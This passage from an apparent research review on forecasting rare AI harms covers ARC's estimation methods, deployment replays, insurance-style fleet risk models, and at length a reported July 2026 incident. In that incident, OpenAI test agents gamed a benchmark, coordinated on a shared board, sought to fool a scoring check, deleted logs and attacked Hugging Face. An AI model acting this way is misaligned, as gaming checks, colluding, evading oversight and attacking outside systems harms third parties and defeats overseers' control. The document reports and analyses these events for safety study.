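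$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\bigl[C(M(x)) = 1\bigr]$$

where $x$ is an input drawn from a distribution $D$, $M(x)$ is the model's action and $C$ is a detector that returns 1 if the action would be catastrophic. ARC's simplest version describes the inputs as a probability distribution and calculates approximately how each layer of the network transforms it. The final layer's distribution then gives the probability of catastrophe, without anyone having run the model on a single input.

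This method could reveal risks far too small to measure by sampling. For example, if the detector responds only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for one input in 100, multiplying the probabilities gives $10^{-40}$. But if one cause activates all 20 features together, the true probability is one in 100. ARC gives an example of the same problem, in which a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no quantity, calculates it again in the next layer, and checks whether the results agree. They always do, but the layer-by-layer method treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the probability of agreement at 50%. ARC calls this version of its approach "fundamentally flawed" for this reason and one other.

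Nobody knows how to build the detector either. ARC's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system examine the stronger one's actions, but the stronger system might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one can't recognise. It might also wait for a signal that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

The results so far are far from practical use. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first experiments, in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, estimated the probability that a small language model would produce one particular word or word fragment. Methods based on the network's structure beat plain sampling but not importance sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that outperforming random sampling became its central goal in 2025. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports doing so for simple networks with random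 weights. With the computing power needed for a million samples, the new method would sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million with an error below 30%. But these networks are untrained, so the result does not show that the method would work on a model that had learned to hide its intentions. ARC eventually plans to train a model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

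### New users, long conversations and tools

These probabilities all depend on the queries as well as the model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used a form of splitting to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. The method needs only the models' answers, and as few as 200 of them. The estimates varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn that they do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

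OpenAI tries to approximate real use by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues kept the beginning of each real conversation and had the new model write the next reply. They studied four models with about 1.3 million conversations. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at any data on its use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 and the largest errors were around a factor of ten. Williams and colleagues found that public chat data also gave useful predictions, so outsiders could do something similar.

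These errors are much smaller than those of the extreme value method, but they concern behaviours common enough to count directly. If a developer replayed all 1.3 million conversations with one new model and found no case of some harmful behaviour, there could still be 2,300 cases in the next billion conversations. Replaying conversations predicts ordinary misbehaviour well, but predicting anything rarer still requires extrapolation.

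Even a perfect replay only shows how the new model would have answered last year's users. A more capable model attracts people with new purposes, and attackers adapt to whatever it refuses. Even small changes in queries can matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. Jones and colleagues did not test their method on changing queries, but they suggest updating the forecast from live data after release, which would help with gradual change but not much with sudden change.

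The formulas also assume that users choose their queries independently, but people copy queries that work. Suppose one query in a billion has a 10% elicitation probability. Among a billion independent queries, it would appear about once, so the expected number of harmful outputs from it is 0.1. If somebody posts it online and 10,000 people try it, the expected number is 1,000.

Long conversations are harder to model because each message depends on the reply before it, and harm can build up gradually, as it did for some chatbot users in crisis. Jones et al. and Angell et al. tested only single exchanges. Importance sampling could in principle cover a whole conversation, but the tester would have to simulate the user, and errors would grow with the conversation's length because the corrections for each reply are multiplied together.

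Harmful outputs are also harder to predict for AI agents that use tools, because what an agent sees next depends on what it has just done. If steps are independent, an agent with a one-in-100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step has about a 1% chance of doing so in a run of 1,000 steps. The steps probably aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep acting on the misunderstanding. OpenAI has extended its replays to coding agents by simulating their tools' responses, so the forecast depends on how realistic those responses are.

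### From the worst output to the worst harm

Elicitation probabilities measure how likely a harmful output is, not how much damage it does. A rude reply and instructions for a weapon can have the same probability. For misuse to cause harm, someone must also believe the output, act on it and succeed. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts 1,000 dangerous answers in a billion queries, one recipient in 1,000 tries to use the information, and one attempt in 100 works. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.01. If the last two rates are each ten times higher, the expected number is one. No test of the model can measure those rates, and the people who try hardest to get a dangerous answer may also be the most likely to use it.

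The forecasts also do not give the risk for an individual user, which depends on which queries the person sends, how often, and what they do with the answers. Two customers of the same chatbot can therefore face very different risks. A developer could combine the elicitation probabilities of each user's queries, but only if it recorded which user sent each query.

An AI agent's output can cause harm without a human acting on it first, such as by deleting a company's records. The damage then depends on which systems the agent can reach, how many copies are running and how quickly somebody stops them.

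## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, 684 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Incident databases would record this as one incident, but investigators published a timeline of what each agent did and when, so researchers can check an aggregate model of the attack against the actions of individual agents.

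### Four days in July

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack using more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work at its offices for six days.

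OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit one particular software flaw. The company meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one of them improvised a message board on infrastructure they all shared, and about 1,200 agents eventually found it. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

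Within hours the agents could produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They had read in the paper describing the test that a second check would examine how an agent got its answer. They spent the next few days looking for a way to fool that check. Of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

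Before the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents had used the same shared software to communicate in May and had caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack stayed at about 22% for 32 hours, from the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July. Early on 11 July, one agent gained access to files on Hugging Face's servers. By 09:30 half of the agents on the board were attacking, and by the evening more than 90% were. Early on 12 July, hundreds of agents stopped running at almost the same moment, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

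An agent's chance of joining the attack depended heavily on when it was running. Of the 502 agents whose runs ended by about 11:00 on 11 July, 13% attacked, compared with 88% of the 704 that ran for longer. Nearly all the agents in both groups were copies of the same model working on the same kind of task. Testing agents one at a time before the experiment would not have revealed either rate, because most of the attackers joined as a result of discoveries made by other agents.

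### When an agent gains by attacking

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026), a preprint dated 2 October, models the decision to join. A mean-field game is a mean-field model in which each individual chooses the action that is best for it, given the average behaviour of the population. That average must also be the one the individuals' choices produce. Here the individuals are AI agents, so the two meanings of "agent" coincide.

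Consider an agent that has already seen an improperly obtained answer. It will score 1 if nobody checks how it got the answer and 0 if somebody does. The model has five quantities:

- $\pi$ is the probability that the agent gives to being checked. ("Belief" is shorthand here for what its reasoning and actions imply.)
- $\psi$ is the rate, per hour of attacking, at which the agent expects to alter its own record so that it passes the check.
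- $\eta$ is the hazard rate that it perceives, meaning the chance per hour that somebody catches it and gives it a score of zero.
- $a$ is the rate at which each attacker helps to find a general method that would fix everybody's record.
- $\varepsilon$ is the weight that the agent puts on benefits to others, and $M$ is the number of agents on the board.

If the agent does nothing, it expects to score $1-\pi$. Attacking for a short time has three effects. It may fix the agent's own record, which raises the expected score from $1-\pi$ to 1, a gain of $\pi$. It may help to find the general method, which is worth $\pi$ to each of $M$ agents and which the attacker discounts by $\varepsilon$. Or it may get the agent caught, which costs it the $1-\pi$ that it already had. So attacking pays when

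$$\pi\,(\psi + \varepsilon a M) > (1-\pi)\,\eta$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the threshold belief:

$$\pi^{**} = \frac{\eta}{\eta + \psi + \varepsilon a M}$$

Graber proves that if $M$ is the board's peak population and every agent's belief is at or below this threshold, no agent ever attacks. Above the threshold, at least some agents will attack if they are present when the board is full enough.

Take an invented example. Let $\eta = 0.2$ and $\psi = 0.05$. With 600 agents on the board, $a = 0.0005$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the collective term $\varepsilon a M$ is 0.15. The threshold is then

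$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.05 + 0.15} = 0.5$$

An agent that thinks the probability of a check is below 0.5 should not attack. If the agents did not care about one another, the collective term would vanish and the threshold would rise to $0.2/0.25 = 0.8$. Above 0.8, every agent attacks at some point, because its own prospects are enough to justify it. Between 0.5 and 0.8, the number of agents that attack depends on how many are present and for how long.

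The formula leaves out what other attackers may discover, because an agent benefits from those discoveries whether or not it attacks. In Graber's basic model, an additional attacker usually makes the others slightly less inclined to attack, since a general fix will arrive sooner and they can wait for it safely. This differs from a bank run, in which each participant encourages the next. Hundreds of agents can still attack within a day because the same public event takes all of them past the threshold.

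### Making the record unalterable

If neither a single agent nor the whole group can alter the record, $\psi$ and $a$ are both zero and the threshold becomes $\eta/\eta = 1$, so no agent attacks unless it is certain of being checked. Partial reductions also help. In the invented example, cutting both $\psi$ and $a$ to a tenth of their original values raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.91.

Graber recommends this measure, and its advantage is that a developer would not need to know what the agents believe or how much they care about one another. But Graber admits that the result is close to true by definition, because in the model an attack can only alter the record. The real agents mostly wanted information, and an agent might attack to find out whether anybody checks, even if it could change nothing.

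A bigger difficulty is that $\psi$ has to be the value the agents expect, and they overestimated it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, by 13 July the agents had found no way to erase evidence from their transcripts after the fact. Some deleted local logs even though they had worked out that these were not the real record. So the true value of $\psi$ for erasing old evidence may have been about zero throughout, and the attack happened anyway. An unalterable record would deter agents like these only if they believed they couldn't alter it.

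Changing $\pi$ is a poor alternative. Agents that are certain nobody will check have no reason to attack, but a developer who tells them so has given up on detecting cheating. Making the check more credible is worse, because it makes altering the evidence more valuable. In Graber's simulations of an artificial population, the share of agents that attacked rose from zero at $\pi = 0.20$ to about two thirds at 0.28 and all of them by 0.40. OpenAI had the worst combination, because its agents had a reason to attack when they believed there would be a check, but there was no check to catch them.

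The remaining option is to raise $\eta$. Doubling it in the invented example raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67. Graber suggests decoy credentials that no legitimate task would use and that alert the defender when used. OpenAI's monitoring could have been much better, since it raised no alert until 19 July, a week after most of the attackers had stopped.

### Fitting the attack curve

Graber's model took as inputs the times when each of 1,206 agents reached the board and when its run ended, both from METR's timeline. Graber then used the model to simulate the attack, with five adjustable parameters and six features of the attack to match.

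| Feature | Record | Basic model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% |
| Time when half of those present were attacking | 11 July, 09:30 | same hour |
| Steady minority before the turn | 22% for 32 hours | never appears |
| Share attacking late on 11 July | 92% | at most 77% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 |
| Median hours left on reaching the board, attackers and others | 26 and 7 | 18 and 14 |

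The model got the extent of participation and the hour of the turn right, but the rest wrong, all for the same reason. It assumes that all agents have the same belief and see the same messages at the same moment, so nearly all of those with similar deadlines cross the threshold together. This produces a sudden jump, whereas the recorded rise was spread over half a day. The model also cannot reproduce a minority that attacks for a day and a half while the majority watches.

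The model also makes a worse error that the last row of the table does not show. Among agents that reached the board around the turn, the real attackers had a median of 19 hours left and the others had 3. The model reverses this, with 11 hours for attackers and 46 for the others. Simulated agents with long runs ahead of them stay out of the attack because they would spend longer at risk of being caught.

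An S-shaped curve with three parameters and no agents fits the cumulative number of attackers better than the model does, with a typical gap from the record of 4.3 percentage points compared with 5.4. The curve isn't a better theory, because it can't be used to predict what would happen if the record were harder to alter. But its better fit does mean that matching the extent and the hour is weak evidence for the theory behind the model. The fit also provides little evidence about what the agents believed, because Graber could change $\pi$ by a factor of 20, adjust $\eta$ to compensate, and get almost the same share of attackers. Rahmandad and Sterman's fitted epidemics had a similar problem.

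### Adding discoveries and differing beliefs

Between the morning of 10 July and the afternoon of 11 July, the agents made six discoveries that extended what an attacker could do. In the model, each discovery raises $\psi$ and so lowers the threshold. If a discovery raised $\psi$ from 0.05 to 0.65 in the invented example, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and agents with a belief of 0.4 would join instead of staying out.

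Graber first tried to make the model generate the discoveries by letting attackers find them at a rate proportional to the number of attackers. When there was a single discovery, it typically arrived 11 hours after the surge it was supposed to cause. With a gradual build-up of knowledge, the delay was about 20 hours. If only attackers search, nothing is found until somebody attacks, and an agent that expects others to make a discovery does better to wait for it. Graber then added a minority of agents that attacked from the start. The steady phase and the turn both appeared, but 72% to 78% of agents ended up attacking instead of 57%.

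Graber entered the six discoveries by hand, each at the hour it actually happened, then varied what the agents believed or how quickly they learned of the discoveries.

| Version | Smallest gap, in percentage points | What it repaired | What it still missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical agents, no discoveries | 5.4 | – | steady minority, late share, joining rate, who attacked |
| Real discoveries added | 6.4 | late share, who attacked | steady minority, joining rate |
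| Discoveries, with delays in hearing of them | 5.7 | joining rate | steady minority |
| Discoveries, with differing beliefs | 2.0 | steady minority, joining rate | late share |
| The same, with no foresight and no interaction | about 2 | steady minority, joining rate | late share, narrowly |

The setting with the smallest overall gap does not always match the most features. Adding the group's discoveries to the model corrected which agents attacked, because an agent with many hours left could still use what the group had found. But it also made the overall gap slightly larger, because all the agents now joined at once.

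Letting the agents' beliefs differ improved the model most. Graber divided the agents into nine equal groups with beliefs ranging from 0.003 to 0.999. With the best-fitting parameters, the threshold starts at 0.40 and falls to 0.015 after the sixth discovery. Two groups are above 0.40, so they attack from the beginning and form the steady minority. Two are below 0.015 and never attack. The other five join one or two groups at a time as the discoveries of 11 July lower the threshold. The model requires two groups that never attack, but this leaves too few agents attacking by the end (76% to 80% in the versions that were otherwise accurate).

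In the last version, the agents ignore one another. Each knows only its own belief, its own deadline and the latest discovery, but the model still matches five of the six features. In the terms of the example with 100 million users, this is a common shock to a population with varied risks, with no need for contagion or a network. Given the discoveries, a modeller could reproduce most of the attack from a list of the agents' beliefs and deadlines.

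This result warrants caution. Once the times of the discoveries are inputs, getting the hour of the turn right is not much of a test. To the preprint's credit, Graber wrote down predictions before running each version, and some turned out to be wrong. But the versions were designed by someone who had already seen the curve. Also, only 21 of the 1,296 settings tried with differing beliefs beat the S-shaped curve.

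The beliefs are also inferred from the curve, not measured. Copies of the same model, reading the same paper and message board, would be unlikely to disagree about the check by a factor of 300. Other differences could have the same effect, because the inequality depends just as much on $\psi$, $\eta$ and $\varepsilon$. Perhaps the steady 22% were the agents that had been asked to work on Hugging Face. The transcripts contain the agents' reasoning, so researchers with access to them could look for what each agent wrote about the check before it joined.

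The fit also does not rule out imitation. Of the 163 agents that reached the board after about 11:00 on 11 July, 87% attacked, typically within 20 minutes of arriving. They found both the discoveries on the board and hundreds of other agents acting on them, and either could have persuaded them to attack.

### A few agents made the discoveries

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the board was running short of budget when a copy with the same task and a much larger budget appeared, and the founder gave the copy its notes. While it was active, the copy sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it. An analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol picked out eleven agents as the main coordinators of the attack itself.

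The discoveries came from this small circle and the agents it directed. One agent took up a request the founder had posted, made the first of the six discoveries on 10 July, and made the breakthrough early on 11 July. Another gained much deeper access that afternoon and was soon coordinating the attack. Graber describes three tiers: about a dozen agents that made discoveries and gave orders, about a hundred that reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 that used them.

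This is why a model of interchangeable agents can't explain the timing. Suppose ten coordinators each make one discovery per 100 hours and 1,000 followers make none. The group then makes one discovery every ten hours. A mean-field model can match that rate by giving all 1,010 agents the same small chance of making a discovery. But in that model, stopping ten agents at random reduces the rate by 1%, and doubling the number of followers nearly doubles it. In the original group, stopping the ten coordinators ends discovery, and adding followers doesn't change the rate.

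The six discoveries came at very roughly one per thousand hours of attacking, summed over all attackers. This is about what would be expected if every agent had an equal chance of making a discovery, so the timing alone would not have shown whether some agents were more likely to make one than others. Who made the discoveries is better evidence. About 65 agents were attacking during most of 10 July, and the agent behind the first discovery made the next morning's breakthrough. If all of them had been equally likely to make it, the chance of it being that agent would have been less than 2%.

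Graber also considers it decisive that all eleven coordinators had stopped running by early 12 July, as the attack wound down. This is much weaker evidence, because 370 agents stopped within 45 minutes during the same early hours, and activity would have fallen sharply whether or not the coordinators were among them.

It is also unclear how much the coordinators differed from the other agents. They seem to have been copies of the same models, and the founder's successor owed its position partly to its large budget and early arrival. As its share of assignments fell from about 20% to 5%, other coordinators became more active. If OpenAI had stopped the leading dozen on 10 July, another dozen might have taken over within hours. Developers may therefore reduce this kind of risk more by limiting budgets and shared channels than by trying to find the leading agents.

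### A game with major players

Graber's proposed next step is a mean-field game with major players. A major player is an individual large enough to affect everybody. The followers respond to the average of the population, as before, and also to what the major players do. The major players choose their own actions with the followers' response in mind. In place of a discovery rate proportional to all attackers, the model would have something like

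$$\lambda(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k\,x_k(t)$$

where $r_k$ is the rate at which coordinator $k$ and the agents working for it make discoveries, and $x_k(t)$ is 1 while that coordinator is running and 0 otherwise. The hundreds of followers would stay in a few aggregate equations, with only a dozen individuals modelled one by one.

Mathematicians have developed the theory of such games, but nobody has modeled this attack as one, and six discoveries are little data for estimating a dozen rates. The model would also need to account for how major players emerge. If it took the eleven known coordinators as given, it could describe the July 2026 attack but couldn't predict how many coordinators would emerge among the next thousand agents.

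Its builders would also need to know who assigned work to whom. METR's public timeline lists the hour when each agent started, first read the board, first wrote to it, joined the attack and stopped, but not who gave the agent orders. Graber asks for one more column, showing whether and when each agent first received work that came from a coordinator. Researchers could then compare agents with and without assignments that arrived in the same hour and had the same time left. If those with assignments attacked earlier or more often, then treating even the followers as interchangeable is a mistake.

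The figures published so far are consistent with either answer. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 were acting on a direct assignment, which is a minority but too many to ignore. Nine of 30 agents had received work from one coordinator's chain of command, which is compatible with a share of anywhere from 15% to 49% among all agents. The comparison would also need to account for how agents were selected, because coordinators may have picked agents that were already keen, and recruiters for risky experiments looked for agents with little time left.

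All these labels also call for caution because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, as the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and is one of the two models that carried out the attack. The arrival and stopping times are probably sound, but the motives and the importance of particular coordinators are less certain.

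Graber's own work also needs checking. It is a preprint by a single author, who used language models to help write the code, search the literature and draft the text. Graber takes responsibility for the mathematics and has published the code so that others can rerun it. The threshold is simple enough to verify by hand, but the fits are not. Some results from hourly simulations disappeared when Graber shortened the time step to 15 minutes.

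Even with more checking, this would still be an analysis of one incident, done afterwards. A real test would fix the parameters first and then predict something new. OpenAI may already have suitable data, because a later group of agents rediscovered the message board after 13 July, outside the period that Wijk and colleagues examined. Researchers could also run experiments, because AI agents, unlike the people in an epidemic, can be run again from the same starting point. They could give fresh agents a copy of the board in a sealed environment, keeping the discoveries but removing all signs of other agents joining, and count how many still attack. OpenAI has locked away the research model that did most of the damage, so for now researchers would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied only about one in twenty attackers.

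## Correlated failures and insured losses

An insurer that covers 10,000 companies against mistakes by AI agents can pay for 100 unrelated mistakes a year, but it may not survive one fault that affects 2,000 of them in the same week. Many losses can occur at once because many agents depend on the same thing (a common shock) or because one failure causes others (contagion). Both may have occurred in the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of copies of one model read the same message board.

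### A shared risk factor in a simulated fleet

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models both mechanisms for fleets of AI agents. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. Their approach comes from banking, where regulators worry about many banks failing together as well as about each bank's loans.

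Their simulation covers 500,000 episodes. Each is a customer session in which an agent takes 12 steps that could do harm. An episode turns hostile, for instance because an attacker has planted instructions in text that the agent reads, when

$$\sqrt{r}\,F + \sqrt{1-r}\,\varepsilon_i < \Phi^{-1}(\pi)$$

Here $F$ is a factor shared by the whole fleet, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation specific to episode $i$. Both are drawn from a standard normal distribution. On average, $\pi$ = 3% of episodes turn hostile, and $\Phi^{-1}(\pi)$, about −1.88, is the value that such a draw falls below 3% of the time. The shared factor has weight $r$ = 0.55.

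In a hostile episode, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4% to 18%, so the chance of at least one in 12 steps rises from 4.7% to 91%. The agent's actions also reach 2.5 times as far, and the recoverable share of the damage falls from 85% to 25%. Because these factors worsen together, multiplying the average chance of harm by its average severity and average reach understates the average loss, giving $838 per episode instead of $1,775. One episode in 100 costs more than $16,764, and 98% of these are hostile. One episode in 1,000 costs more than $373,084.

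Those figures describe single episodes. For whole fleets, Nagaraj and Lee calculated the reserve per agent that would cover recoverable financial losses 99% of the time:

| Fleet | Reserve per agent | Reserve for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | about $39,000 |
| 256 agents on a shared model | $782 | about $200,000 |

The shared model makes the fleet five times as expensive to cover. Nagaraj and Lee's own figures contradict their claim that such a fleet gets essentially no benefit from pooling its risks. With no benefit, 256 agents would need 256 × $2,245, or about $575,000.

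In the formula, the extra cost comes from rare, bad values of $F$. When $F$ is at its median, only 0.25% of episodes turn hostile. This share rises to 41% when $F$ is at its 1-in-100 worst level, and to 73% at its 1-in-1,000 worst level. Raising $r$ to 0.80 increases the 1-in-100 figure from 41% to 67%, while each episode's chance of turning hostile stays at 3%. This is consistent with Nagaraj and Lee's tests, in which raising $r$ to 0.80 broke none of the limits they had set on harm in a single episode.

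Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these numbers to be plausible and did not estimate them from data, so the fivefold cost illustrates how a shared model could affect a fleet but is not a forecast.

### The floor under a large fleet

A simpler version of the common shock can be solved by hand. The loss from agent $k$ is

$$L_k = M B + \xi_k$$

where $B$ equals 1 if the shock happens and 0 otherwise, $M$ is the damage it does to each agent, and $\xi_k$ is the agent's own independent loss. As the fleet grows, the independent losses average out, but the shock does not.

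Nagaraj and Lee measure the tail of the total loss by expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. They set $M$ to 1, the probability of the shock to 3% and the average independent loss to 0.15, so the expected loss per agent is 0.18. The shock accounts for three fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so the expected shortfall per agent approaches 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 as the fleet grows. Their simulation of up to 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the expected shortfall per agent would fall towards 0.15.

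The measure works less well for rarer disasters. If the shock has a probability of one in 1,000, the expected shortfall is only 0.17, barely above the expected loss of 0.151, yet the shock costs 1.15 per agent when it occurs. An insurer that looked only at the average loss in the worst 5% of cases would hardly notice this risk.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't lower the minimum level of irreversible harm, and that only measures taken in advance can, such as removing an agent's power to make irrevocable payments or reducing dependence on one model. Their proof largely assumes this conclusion, because it takes as a premise that human review cannot stop an irreversible action. Their simulation supports prevention better. Simulated reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined, including irreversible ones, but about 660 irreversible events per million sessions still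 got through because reviewers had limited capacity and made mistakes.

### When one failure causes the next

To model contagion, Nagaraj and Lee link each agent to an average of $c$ randomly chosen others. A compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability $q$, so the average number of onward transmissions is $\beta = cq$. If $\beta$ is below 1, every outbreak stays small. Above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share $S$ of the fleet, which solves

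$$S = 1 - e^{-\beta S}$$

An agent escapes only if no compromised agent transmits to it. It receives an average of $\beta S$ transmissions, so the Poisson probability of receiving none is $e^{-\beta S}$. The solution for $S$ is 31% when $\beta = 1.2$, 64% when $\beta = 1.6$, and 80% when $\beta = 2$.

A deterministic model, such as the epidemic equations that Rahmandad and Sterman tested, treats this solution as what always happens. If one agent in a fleet of 10,000 is compromised and $\beta$ is 1.2, about 3,100 agents end up compromised. In an agent-level model, the first agent may pass the problem to nobody, or to two others that pass it to nobody. Let $d$ be the probability that a chain starting from one agent dies out. It dies out only if every chain that the agent starts does, which gives

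$$d = e^{-1.2\,(1-d)}$$

The solution is $d$ = 69%, so the chance of a large outbreak is 31%. (The chance and the size are equal here because $1-d$ and $S$ solve the same equation.) Outbreaks that die out compromise about six agents on average.

| One compromised agent, $\beta = 1.2$ | Deterministic equation | Agent-level model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large outbreak | 100% | 31% |
| Share of the fleet compromised in a large outbreak | 31% | 31% |
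| Average share compromised over all outbreaks | 31% | 10% |

The deterministic equation overstates the average damage by a factor of three, but it can also lead people to underestimate the risk, which is the more dangerous mistake for a rare disaster. Someone who believes the equation and sees one outbreak die out will conclude that $\beta$ must be below 1 and the fleet is safe. But a fleet with $\beta = 1.2$ has a 15% chance of getting through five separate outbreaks without a large one, and a sixth could still compromise nearly a third of the agents.

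The equation is more accurate when many agents are compromised at once. With ten independent starting points, the chance that every chain dies out is 2%. A common shock can therefore set off a contagion that would probably have died out if it had started with one agent. Attackers can also compromise many agents at once on purpose. Dividing a fleet into $m$ isolated segments limits an outbreak that starts in one place to a share $S/m$ of the fleet, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who gets into every segment removes that protection.

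The 69% comes from one line of algebra, without simulating individual agents. Differences between agents can change the result, however. Suppose that one agent in ten is a coordinator that passes a problem to an average of 12 agents, while the rest pass it to none, and that all agents are equally likely to receive it. The average across the fleet is still 1.2, and a large outbreak still reaches 31% of the fleet. But the chance that a problem starting at a random agent causes a large outbreak falls from 31% to 3%. The chance is 31% if the first compromised agent is a coordinator and zero otherwise. An insurer that knew only the average would overestimate the chance of a large outbreak tenfold and would not know which agents to protect.

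The figure of 1.2 is also debatable because it adds 0.8 transmissions through technical routes, such as shared passwords, to 0.4 through persuasion, in which a compromised agent talks another into a harmful action. Adding them is right only if a persuaded agent can then spread the problem by both routes. If it can only persuade other agents, neither number exceeds 1 and a large outbreak can't happen. Nagaraj and Lee think persuaded agents would usually spread the problem by both routes, for example by writing to files that other agents read, but they present this as a judgement.

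### Telling a common shock from contagion

If an insurer sees 500 claims in one week, a bad update could have hit all 500 customers, or one customer's agent could have compromised the others. Nagaraj and Lee warn that aggregate data can't separate these explanations without strong assumptions. Records of when each agent failed and which agents it had contacted would help distinguish them, and experiments that vary which agents may contact one another would help more. The distinction matters because restricting contact between agents slows contagion but does nothing about a bad update.

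Copying between agents is a third mechanism that can produce the same pattern. If each agent copies a fraction $\lambda$ of the average behaviour of the others, the average loss is multiplied by $1/(1-\lambda)$. A constant $\lambda$ makes losses larger without making them uncertain. But if agents copy more under stress, their losses rise together even when every agent runs on a different model. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, $\lambda$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 under stress, which raises the average loss from 0.167 to 0.375.

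They call the rise under stress a conjecture, and the evidence they cite on copying is mildly reassuring. In a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee, language models trading in a simulated market followed the crowd against their own information in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for human professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit did this more often when doing so was profitable. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment under stress.

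### Four agents and room for two

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests whether language models overload a shared resource. In the main comparison, four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource such as electricity, and the system can supply two units. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and at most two agents do so, or if it holds back and more than two request one. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents can't communicate, but they see the number of requests in recent rounds.

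If each agent flipped a coin, three or four would request a unit in 31.25% of rounds. Small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. Large ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choice at the same time. For agents that each make a request with probability $p$, the variance of the number of requests is

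$$Np(1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them. Positive correlation means more rounds in which nearly everyone makes a request and more in which hardly anyone does.

The overload rates are weak evidence for this explanation, because agents can also overload a system by making requests too often. Four agents that independently made requests 74% of the time would overload it in about 72.5% of rounds. Correlation alone can't produce that rate. An overload takes at least three requests, so agents that average two requests per round can cause one in at most two thirds of rounds, however closely they coordinate. The large models must therefore have requested more, on average, than the system could supply.

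The scoring encourages frequent requests. If four independent players all make requests with the same probability, and none can gain by changing it, that probability is about 65% and they overload the system in 57% of rounds. The small models therefore did slightly better than self-interested players would, and the large ones did worse. The coin-flip benchmark describes agents that try to keep the system within capacity, but the scoring doesn't reward that.

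Mori and Johnson measured correlation directly in some runs with three agents, room for only one, and the same personality instructions for all three. Their index runs from 1, when all agents act identically, to 3, when their choices are uncorrelated. Groups of language models scored between 2.88 and 2.98, and the coin-flip control scored 2.80, so by this measure the models were no more correlated than coin flips. However, three agents that nearly always make a request will score as uncorrelated even though they behave almost identically.

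Those runs do show a different kind of common cause. Giving every agent the same instruction raised or lowered all their demand at once. Agents told to be optimistic overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, and agents told to be cautious did so in 25%. This matters to an insurer as much as correlation from round to round, because a company may give the same instructions to thousands of agents.

The difference between large and small models is also uncertain because Mori and Johnson varied personalities and methods of adding randomness along with model size, and they give no confidence intervals. Some of their figures are hard to reconcile. They put 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a group whose members took part in an overload in 21% of rounds on average, but an overload rate of 72.5% would require an average of at least 54%. Three or four agents are also too few to show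 how a fleet of thousands would behave.

### Frequency, severity and lists of events

Insurers usually model claims by frequency and severity. They estimate how many loss events to expect and how much each will cost, then add up the losses:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

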